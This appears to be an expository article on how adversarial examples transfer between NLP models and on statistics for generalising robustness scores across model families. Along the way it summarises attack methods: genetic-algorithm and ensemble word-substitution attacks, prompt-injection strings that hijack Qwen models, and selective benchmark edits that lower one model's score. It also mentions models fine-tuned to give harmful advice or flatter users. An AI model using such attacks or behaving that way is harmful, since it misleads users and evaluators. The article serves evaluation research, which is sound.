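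| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: bidirectional LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT type | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Each type of model was easiest to fool with examples made against models of the same type. Examples made against BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while those made against LSTMs fooled BERT-type models only 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models rely on more of the words in a text, while the older networks often depend on a few keywords. Changing one keyword may therefore be enough to fool an LSTM but make little difference to BERT.

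#### Attacking several models at once

Examples transferred better when the researchers attacked a small group of models together. They averaged the scores the models gave each label and searched for edits that changed the group's answer. They chose the group with a second genetic algorithm, which looked for models that together covered the weaknesses of the whole pool. The resulting examples fooled the remaining models more often than examples made against a single model did, and in some cases more often than examples made against another copy of the target itself. Adding models helped less once a group had more than six.

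The researchers also tried the method on models outside the pool, this time on natural language inference. They used a group of six models to derive general rules for replacing words, rather than reusing the group's adversarial examples. Each rule had a score for how much damage it does, and the researchers applied the most damaging rules to SNLI, changing up to 30% of the words.

| Model outside the pool | Rules, no queries to the model | Fresh TextFooler attack |
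|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| XLNet | 68.4% | 67.7% |

The rules had about the same attack success rates as TextFooler, which queried each model roughly 24 times per example. They also worked on XLNet, a pretrained Transformer, so they were not limited to older networks.

Some of that success may be spurious. The paper's rules for film reviews include replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" and "average" with "mediocre", which can change a sentence's meaning. An edit that changes the correct label will seem to transfer to every competent model, because each will rightly change its prediction.

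### What a 40% transfer rate does to a fixed test set

Suppose three models classify the same 1,000 texts correctly, and a new attack on any one of them succeeds on 900, so they are equally easy to attack. A researcher attacks model A, keeps the 900 altered texts that it misclassifies, and publishes them as a test set. Model B misclassifies 40% of these texts, and model C misclassifies 19%.

| Model | Accuracy under a fresh attack | Texts it gets wrong on the fixed set | Accuracy on the fixed set |
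|---|---|---|---|
| A (the source) | 10% | 900 of 900 | 0% |
| B | 10% | 360 of 900 | 60% |
| C | 10% | 171 of 900 | 81% |

The test measures only how closely each model's weaknesses resemble A's, but it makes B seem far more robust than A, and C more robust still. These rates are realistic, because Yuan and colleagues found transfer rates of about 40% between BERT-type models and 19% from LSTMs to BERT-type models. Even a model fairly closely related to the source model can therefore look robust.

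Their published results include a real example of the same problem. The replacement rules produce the same altered texts for every model, as in a fixed test set, while the genetic algorithm generates new attacks for each model.

| Test | Attack success on LSTM | Attack success on BERT | BERT's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, fixed rules | 75.9% | 33.0% | 42.9 points |
| AG News, fresh genetic attack | 80.7% | 65.5% | 15.2 points |
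| Film reviews, fixed rules | 95.3% | 58.3% | 37.0 points |
| Film reviews, fresh genetic attack | 97.4% | 92.8% | 4.6 points |

BERT was harder to fool in every row, so its lead is probably real. But on film reviews, the fixed rules made the lead look eight times as large. The size of the difference also depends on which fresh attack is used. With PWWS, BERT's lead was 30.9 points on news and 16.7 on film reviews.

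### From older classifiers to newer language models

If examples made to fool BERT rarely fool newer language models, a fixed test set of them will make almost any new model look robust. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) provides some direct evidence. It altered texts until they fooled toxicity detectors based on BERT and RoBERTa, then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, a Llama model that Meta trained to screen for harmful content.

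On ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups, 8% to 15% of the examples transferred. Among the toxic statements alone, the rate was 31% to 42%, close to the rates between older networks. A newer and much larger model is therefore not automatically immune to attacks designed for BERT.

On Jigsaw, a dataset of rude and offensive comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% of examples transferred, but these low rates are weak evidence of robustness. An example counted as transferred only if Llama Guard had classified the original text correctly, and it recognised just 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments because its definition of harm doesn't include ordinary rudeness. If all the examples had been toxic, a rate of 3.1% would mean that nearly half of its correct answers became wrong. The paper concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture. Transfer does seem to depend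 on the dataset, but a study with one target model cannot rule out an effect of architecture.

Other attacks can be much more specific to one model family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), text strings designed to hijack one small Qwen model succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but under 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

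Transfer can also be low by design. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025) report finding small edits to MMLU questions that lower one model's score while hardly affecting the others, and that can change the ranking. A developer who wanted to make a competitor look fragile could therefore do so with a test set whose questions all seem reasonable.

Test builders have responded by updating their source models. Kumar and Mishra describe AdvGLUE++, a successor to *Adversarial GLUE*, as larger and aimed at newer language models. But once a test set is fixed, its source models don't change. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models, still relies on AdvGLUE++, which it dates to 2023. A model from 2025 or 2026 that does well on AdvGLUE++ has withstood attacks built against models at least two years older, and a new attack could produce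 a very different result.

### Selecting examples that transfer

When Wang and colleagues built *Adversarial GLUE*, they tried to find weaknesses that models share rather than those specific to one model. They kept a machine-altered text only if it fooled all three of their source models, which were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. This requirement and the limit on changed words together removed around 60% to 80% of the altered texts.

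The filter seems not to have covered the whole benchmark. About a third of the 4,978 test items are either human-written or contain a distracting addition, such as a random web address, and Wang and colleagues considered these valid without further selection.

The paper's evidence that the examples transfer is that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, even though ELECTRA was not a source model. The table gives average scores over five tasks. Its BERT and RoBERTa models had different random seeds from the source models.

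| Model | Related to a source model? | GLUE | *Adversarial GLUE* | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Yes | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA-Large | No | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Yes | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5-Large | No | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | No | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa-Large | No | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

ELECTRA's low average is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from two inference tasks, MNLI and RTE. ELECTRA did at least as well as RoBERTa on three of the five tasks. It scored 23% on RTE, where guessing would give 50% and reversing its answers would give 77%. This could be because ELECTRA shares a shortcut with the source models or because its labels don't match the benchmark's, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

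The other three models without a link to the sources had the three smallest drops. T5 was a point behind RoBERTa on GLUE but 6.6 points ahead on *Adversarial GLUE*. This could mean that T5 is more robust, or that the test was aimed at RoBERTa. Items made from templates can help distinguish these explanations, because they didn't come from an attack on any model. On those from CheckList, which test the order of events and negation, T5 scored 69% and RoBERTa 38%. On a set about numerical reasoning, RoBERTa led by 5 points. T5's advantage therefore extended beyond the examples aimed at RoBERTa, and at least some of it is probably real.

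Requiring transfer between three models makes a test less specific to any one of them, but all three were relatives of BERT. An example that all three get wrong may still rely on something that BERT-type models have in common but T5 or Llama lacks. The work of Yuan and colleagues suggests that the source models should differ more, particularly in tokenisation and architecture, and that half a dozen may be enough. Phang and colleagues suggest something similar for AFLite, although they point out that it would take more computation and would still over-select the examples that people disagree about.

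A simpler way to compare two particular models is to use a balanced test, with half of the examples built against each model. Suppose model A scores 30% on examples built against A and 60% on examples built against B, while B scores 60% on the first set and 30% on the second. Either set alone shows a 30-point difference between the models, but both score 45% on the balanced test.

### Renewing the test

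On Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues replace the source model with a stronger one after each round. People write examples against the current model, other people check the labels, and the results become both a test set and training data. For their fourth round of inference data, which continued ANLI, they used two source models with different architectures so that the examples would depend less on either.

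In one study, trained analysts wrote posts that fooled a RoBERTa model for detecting hate speech, and the researchers retrained the model after each of four rounds. The models from later rounds were the most accurate on the data from every round. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's developers had tested. If the analysts had only been finding quirks of one RoBERTa model, the retraining would probably not have helped so much on a test developed separately.

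Renewing a test set makes scores harder to compare over time, because 60% on one round does not mean the same as 60% on the next. Writers may also focus so much on the latest model's weaknesses that nobody notices when later models relearn old mistakes. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing on all past rounds and on good fixed test sets, perhaps giving more weight to recent rounds. An ANLI example also cost more to write and check, at about $1.00 compared with $0.64 for MNLI and $0.50 for SNLI, and the price is likely to rise as models become harder to fool.

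A new round also puts the current source model at a disadvantage against models released later. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot account for models that are not yet in the loop. They assume that a varied group of good models will make mistakes similar enough to those of a future model, but say they cannot guarantee this.

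## What tested models say about an untested one

Like Kiela and colleagues, anyone who applies a robustness result to an untested model has to assume that the model resembles those already tested. How strong this assumption has to be depends on how the untested model is related to the tested ones.

| Untested model | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A relative of tested models | From OPT 2.7B and 13B to OPT 30B | Models in one family differ little, and the developers made this one in much the same way |
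| A model from a new family | From BERT, T5 and OPT to Llama | The tested families are roughly a random sample of the families a user might choose from |
| A model from a later generation | From models of 2023 to models of 2026 | The things that determined older models' scores still have the same effect |

Tested models are never a random sample, because researchers choose ones that are popular, available and small enough to run. Ailem and colleagues similarly object that people tend to treat test questions as a random sample of real use, even though use differs between applications. The calculations below still assume random sampling, so they show how much error remains in the best case.

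### Where the variation in scores comes from

A robustness score, such as a model's accuracy after typos, can be split into parts:

score = overall average + family + model + dataset + (family × dataset) + residual

Each part after the overall average is a number of points above or below it, and each has its own variance.

| Part | What a large variance means |
|---|---|
| Family | Some families do better than others on every dataset |
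| Model within family | Relatives differ on every dataset, perhaps because of size or fine-tuning |
| Dataset | Some datasets are harder for every model |
| Family × dataset | The best family depends on the dataset, as with OPT and OLMo2 on SciTail and PAWS |
| Residual | A model has an unusual result on one dataset, or the score is noisy because of random seeds or a small test |

A random-effects model treats the families, models and datasets in a study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. If the parts that make up a score are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

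The approach comes from generalisability theory, which psychologists and education researchers developed to find out how much a test result would change with other questions or examiners. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large a benchmark needs to be when a language model grades it, cites two of the theory's main works, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*.

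The theory separates what the researcher wants to learn about (the object of measurement) from the conditions that could have been different (the facets). For example, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three ways of prompting a model as a sample of the many strategies in common use. This lets it make a claim about prompting in general, although three is a small sample for that.

The theory also has separate reliability measures for rankings and scores. The dataset variance counts as error only for scores, because a dataset that is equally hard for every model leaves the ranking unchanged.

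*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to current language models, with models as the object of measurement and four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software wrapped around a model) as the facets. The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects stable differences between the models. It was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the benchmarks' ranking of the models could be anywhere from completely unreliable to very reliable.

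The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance, so a model's relative position depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper projects a coefficient of 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Nearly all of that gain would come from the added benchmarks. If the interaction were the only source of error, tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.50 with no extra scaffolds.

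### Twelve models from three families

In a constructed example, a researcher tests 12 models on one dataset, four from each of three families. The standard deviation is 6 points between families and 3 points between models within a family. (With only one dataset, the 6 points combine the family part and the family × dataset part, which the researcher can't tell apart.) The standard error of the average score is

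√(6²/3 + 3²/12) = √12.75 ≈ 3.6 points

If the researcher treated the 12 models as independent, the estimated error would be √((6² + 3²)/12) ≈ 1.9 points, about half the true error.

Predicting the score of a single new model is harder than estimating the average, because the new model also differs from the average. For a model from a new family, the prediction error is

√(6² + 3² + 12.75) ≈ 7.6 points

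| Models tested | Standard error of the average | Prediction error for a model from a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in 3 families | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 30 in 3 families | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 12 in 12 families | 1.9 | 7.0 |

Adding 18 models from the same three families achieves almost nothing. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula for this loss of information, which is the same one that applied to related test questions. If ρ is the share of the variance that lies between families, here 36/45 = 0.8, then 12 models in groups of four are worth

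12 / (1 + 0.8 × (4 − 1)) ≈ 3.5

independent models. Thirty models in three families are worth about 3.7, and no number of models from those families could be worth more than 3.75.

The prediction is much better for a model from a family already tested. If the study includes four models from that family, the researcher can use the family's average, and the error is √(3² + 3²/4) ≈ 3.4 points. The same study can therefore be quite informative about the next OPT model but nearly useless for a new company's first model.

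#### How well three families show the variance

In practice, the researcher would have to estimate the 6-point standard deviation from the data, and three families give a very imprecise estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three values runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. For an estimate of 6 points, that is about 3 to 38 points. With 12 families, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

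Testing more families mainly helps by narrowing the prediction interval for a new model's score. Going from three families to 12 shrinks the 95% interval from roughly ±30 points to ±15, once the researcher allows for uncertainty in the variance. The prediction error falls only from 7.6 to 7.0 points, since most of it comes from the new model itself.

Ordinary significance tests are also unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups, and says that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Those figures treat each model as its own group, so grouping the models by family makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer groups.

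*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which compares refusals by models from different countries, uses a wild-cluster bootstrap for this reason. The method assumes that the effect is zero, then creates many artificial datasets by multiplying all of each model's residuals by one random weight. The researcher checks how often these datasets show an effect as large as the observed one. This makes the test more accurate, but it adds no information about untested families.

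Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a model with one component for the language family and another for the individual language, and uses it to study whether two grammatical features are correlated. The correlation between families was clearly positive, with a 95% credible interval of 0.49 to 0.86. Within families, the interval was −0.67 to 0.98, too wide to establish even whether the correlation was positive or negative.

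#### What counts as a family

Linguists count a language with no known relatives as its own family. This is riskier with language models, because a model with a new name may descend from an existing one. OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, for instance, both descend from Mistral 7B. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) built family trees of models by measuring how similarly they continue the same pieces of text.

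Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom formed clear groups in these trees, but Falcon, OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 were more mixed. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models had trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Counting them as three independent families might therefore overstate the evidence in a study.

Models in a family can also share particular weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, found that models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did worse on questions that a model from the same company had helped choose.

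### Leaving out a whole family

Leave-one-family-out testing checks predictions for new families without waiting for one to appear:

1. Remove every model of one family from the data, including models that other developers built from it.
2. Fit the prediction rule to the remaining families.
3. Predict the scores of the removed models and record the errors.
4. Repeat this for every family and report the errors for each one, since a good average can hide a family for which the rule fails.

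Testing predictions by removing one model at a time gives a misleadingly small error, because the removed model's relatives stay in the data. In the constructed example, the researcher could predict the removed model from its three remaining relatives with an error of about 3.5 points. Removing the whole family and predicting from the average of the other two families raises the error to about 8.0 points. That is slightly above the 7.6 points expected for a new family, because the prediction uses two families instead of three.

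*ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system that recommends models for particular tasks, likewise notes that removing results at random only tests the system on kinds of models already in its data. For a harder test, the paper removes 13 entire families totaling 4,943 models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

Yax and colleagues predicted language models' scores on six common benchmarks, including MMLU, from how similarly the models continued the same texts. They gave each model the beginnings of 128 texts and sampled 32 continuations per text. They then fitted a regression from these similarities to benchmark scores and evaluated it with leave-one-family-out testing. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variance.

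Explaining 48% of the variance leaves a lot of error. If scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction errors would have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.48) ≈ 7.2 points. The errors could be larger, because correlation doesn't measure constant bias. Predictions that were all 15 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the true scores. The benchmarks measured ordinary accuracy, so it is unclear whether robustness would be equally predictable.

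Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, report errors in percentage points, though for a different kind of outcome. They fine-tuned five models on harmful advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe answers about that subject and about others, such as home repairs. In similar experiments, they trained models to flatter the user. After a probit conversion, the rate on the training subject predicted the rate on other subjects roughly linearly, much as accuracy on familiar text often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar text.

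The researchers fitted the line without one model or one family, then used it to predict the rates for the missing models.

| Behaviour | Median error, one model left out | Median error, one family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 10.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Flattery | 9.9 points | 10.6 points |

The small differences between the two columns are very weak evidence that families hardly matter. Of the five models, two were from Qwen and the other three were each from a different family. For those three, leaving out the family is the same test as leaving out the model.

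The study is better evidence that a close fit doesn't guarantee good predictions. In all 14 pairs of subjects in the main full-model results, the line had an R² of at least about 0.9 when the researchers fitted it to all the models. When they left out a family, R² had a median of 0.65 for unsafe answers and was negative in 6 of 40 tests. A negative value means that the errors were larger than if someone had simply guessed the missing family's average every time. (A real forecaster wouldn't know that average, so this is a demanding standard.)

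OLMo 3 was one of the exceptions. After training on extreme sports, the models' unsafe medical advice rose with their unsafe sports advice. The slope was 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models and 0.16 for OLMo 3, which nobody could have learned by testing only the other four.

### Predicting a score from other scores

A new model is usually released with some published scores, which can help predict the missing ones. In the simplest case, researchers predict its out-of-distribution accuracy from its ordinary accuracy, using the trend across tested models. With more known scores, they often use ridge regression, which gives each score a weight and penalises large weights so that the formula doesn't fit the tested models too closely.

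*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests this on models that handle both images and text. It predicts a model's score on each of four benchmarks from its scores on 13 or 14 others. When the formula was fitted to a single model, the average error was 0.11 to 0.21, depending on the benchmark. With the largest number of models available, 64 or 128, the error was 0.04 to 0.10, or 4 to 10 percentage points if the scores are proportions. Using more than 64 models hardly reduced it.

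These errors are probably lower than they would be for a new family. The paper split the models at random, so many of the test models were probably related to models used to fit the formula.

Another approach is to run the new model on a small part of a benchmark and predict its full score. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that are informative about the full score but don't repeat one another. Their method did well with results from 30 or 50 earlier models but did poorly with very few. When there are more questions than models, many different sets of weights on the questions fit the data equally well, and you can't tell from the data which will work for the next model.

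Questions chosen using some model families can also rank models from other families incorrectly. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) selects the questions that best separate models in some families, then uses only those to rank models from other families. The ranking was perfect on five of nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. On two combinations that used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Kendall's tau was −0.27 and −0.33, so about two-thirds of the pairs were in the wrong order, and the paper notes that there was no warning sign.

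A method that chose questions separately for each model as the test went on scored 0.57 and 0.87 on the same two combinations. It averaged 0.76 over all nine, better than the fixed selection's 0.63. Adapting to the new model seems to protect against choosing questions that suit only the old ones.

Results from one relative can help a great deal. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict how a large model will do from its size, the amount of text in its training data, and the scores of the smallest model in its family. They assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, determine the scores on all benchmarks:

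skill = family's starting level + effect of size and training data

The method treats the effect of size and training data as the same for every family but gives each family its own starting level. One tested model is enough to estimate that level, which plays the same role as the family term in the random-effects model. If a small Llama model reasons better than its size and training data would suggest, the method predicts that a large Llama model will too.

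Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks and found that it often beat simpler formulas. On some benchmarks, a version with the same starting level for every family did about as well, which suggests that family mattered little beyond size and training data. In most cases, though, the method still needed at least one tested model from the family. The researchers also treated the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as separate families, which raised the number of families from 30 to 53. For their purposes, instruction tuning changed a model too much to group the two versions together.

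### Why later generations are different

Leave-one-family-out testing usually compares families from about the same period. A prediction method that passes this test can still fail on a later generation of models, because developers learn from earlier models and from the benchmarks.

#### New ways of adapting models

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which altered 500 past questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and tested 16 models. Eleven were ordinary language models from seven families, and five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

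The ordinary models lost 18.8% to 50.0% of their original score on the altered questions, while four of the five reasoning models lost 9.5% to 12.8%. Someone who had tested only the ordinary models, even though they came from a fairly varied sample of families, would have expected the reasoning models to do much worse than they did.

Knowing a model's family would not have been enough to predict its robustness. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, but the change in training mattered more here than the shared base. V3 answered 52.8% of the original questions correctly and lost 18.8% of that score on the altered ones, while R1 answered 92.0% and lost 10.0%.

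#### Solved datasets

If every new model scores between 97% and 99% on an old dataset, the standard deviation between families must be far below 6 points, so an estimate from older models no longer applies. The solved sentiment pairings suggest that the next strong model will do well on film reviews, but they provide little evidence of how it will perform on other tasks.

#### Test data seen in training

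Public test questions can end up in the training data of later models. A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can solve 60% of the other questions will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. If rewording the questions stops it from recognising the memorised ones, its score will fall to 60%, and the 12-point loss will look like poor robustness. If the developer had trained the model on the reworded questions instead, it would look unusually robust.

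Huang and colleagues designed *ThinkBench* partly to deal with this. For each question, language models write a version with a new setting. For example, an equation becomes a problem about the growth of two plant species. Three further versions contain typos or irrelevant text. On these altered questions, the tested model gets half the credit for solving the version with the new setting and the other half only if it solves all three of the others.

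On average, models lost 24.9% of their score on AIME questions from 1983 to 2023, but only 11.8% on questions from 2024. Huang and colleagues conclude that the older questions had leaked into the training data. They also note that OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on the older questions and 50% on those from 2024, although people found the 2024 exam about as hard as earlier ones.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because nobody checked the training data. Several other things could have contributed to the difference:

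- **Few questions.** The 2024 set has only 30 questions. One model, o1-preview, went from the equivalent of 15 correct answers to 14.5.
- **Different models.** The published figures show that the 24.9% covers all 16 models, while the 11.8% leaves out four that solved none of the original 2024 questions. For the 12 models with both figures, the average losses are 19.8% and 11.8%, so the difference is smaller but still there.
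- **Strict scoring.** A model with a 90% chance of solving any version of a question would solve all three attacked versions only 73% of the time. Its score on the altered questions would be about 81%, a loss of 9.5% without any leakage or sensitivity to wording. This affects both sets, but not necessarily equally.
- **Unchecked rewrites.** Three students confirmed that the altered 2024 questions kept their correct answers. The human check did not cover the older questions, so broken ones could explain some of the larger loss.

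The 2024 questions may not have been new to every model either. R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini came out after that exam was public. If they had trained on both sets, they should show similar losses on the two. Their losses were fairly close, at 10.0% and 6.3% for R1 and 9.5% and 6.5% for o3-mini, but 30 questions provide only weak evidence. A more direct study would compare questions known to be in a model's training data with similar ones known to be absent, but this is rarely possible for closed models.

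### How to spend a fixed budget

The random-effects model can also help a researcher decide what to test. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses generalisability theory to decide whether an audit needs more models or more repetitions. The same approach works for families, models and datasets. With f families, m models in each and d datasets, the variance of the average score is

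family/f + model/(f × m) + dataset/d + (family × dataset)/(f × d) + residual/(f × m × d)

where each word stands for the variance of that part. To reduce the error, the researcher should increase whichever number reduces the largest terms.

Suppose the variances are 20 for family, 5 for model, 100 for dataset, 16 for family × dataset and 4 for the residual. On a single dataset, these give the same standard deviations as before, 6 points between families and 3 within them. The researcher can do 48 runs, each of which tests one model on one dataset. The table gives the standard error, in points, for three questions the researcher might ask.

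| Design | Average over all families and datasets | Average over all families, on the tested datasets only | Difference between two tested families, over all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 families, 4 models each, 4 datasets | 5.8 | 2.9 | **3.3** |
| 12 families, 1 model each, 4 datasets | 5.2 | **1.6** | 4.5 |
| 3 families, 1 model each, 16 datasets | **3.9** | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The best design depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how robust language models are in general should add datasets, because datasets vary most. A company that cares only about its own four datasets should add families. Adding models per family helps to compare particular families or predict how robust the next model in one of them will be.

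For the average over all families and datasets, one model per family is always the most efficient choice if every run costs the same. The best ratio of families to datasets is then

f / d = (family variance + model variance) / dataset variance

which is 25/100 here, or about one family for every four datasets. A slightly less efficient design may still be better in practice. Six families on eight datasets give a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 3.9 for three families on 16, and provide a better estimate of how much families differ. The researcher should also test two or three models from some families, because with one model from each, nobody can separate the family variance from the model variance.

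The formula assumes that the datasets are as varied as the ones the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A fifth set of film reviews would add much less information than a first set of inference questions. A new dataset may also need people to check thousands of labels, while running another small model on existing questions takes little work.

It makes sense to keep part of the budget for testing a later generation directly once it is available. In the one-dataset example, the scores of 12 models from three families predicted a new family's score with an error of 7.6 points. If the new model's accuracy is around 80%, testing it on 28 questions from that dataset would be equally precise, because √(0.8 × 0.2 / 28) ≈ 0.076. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 2 points.
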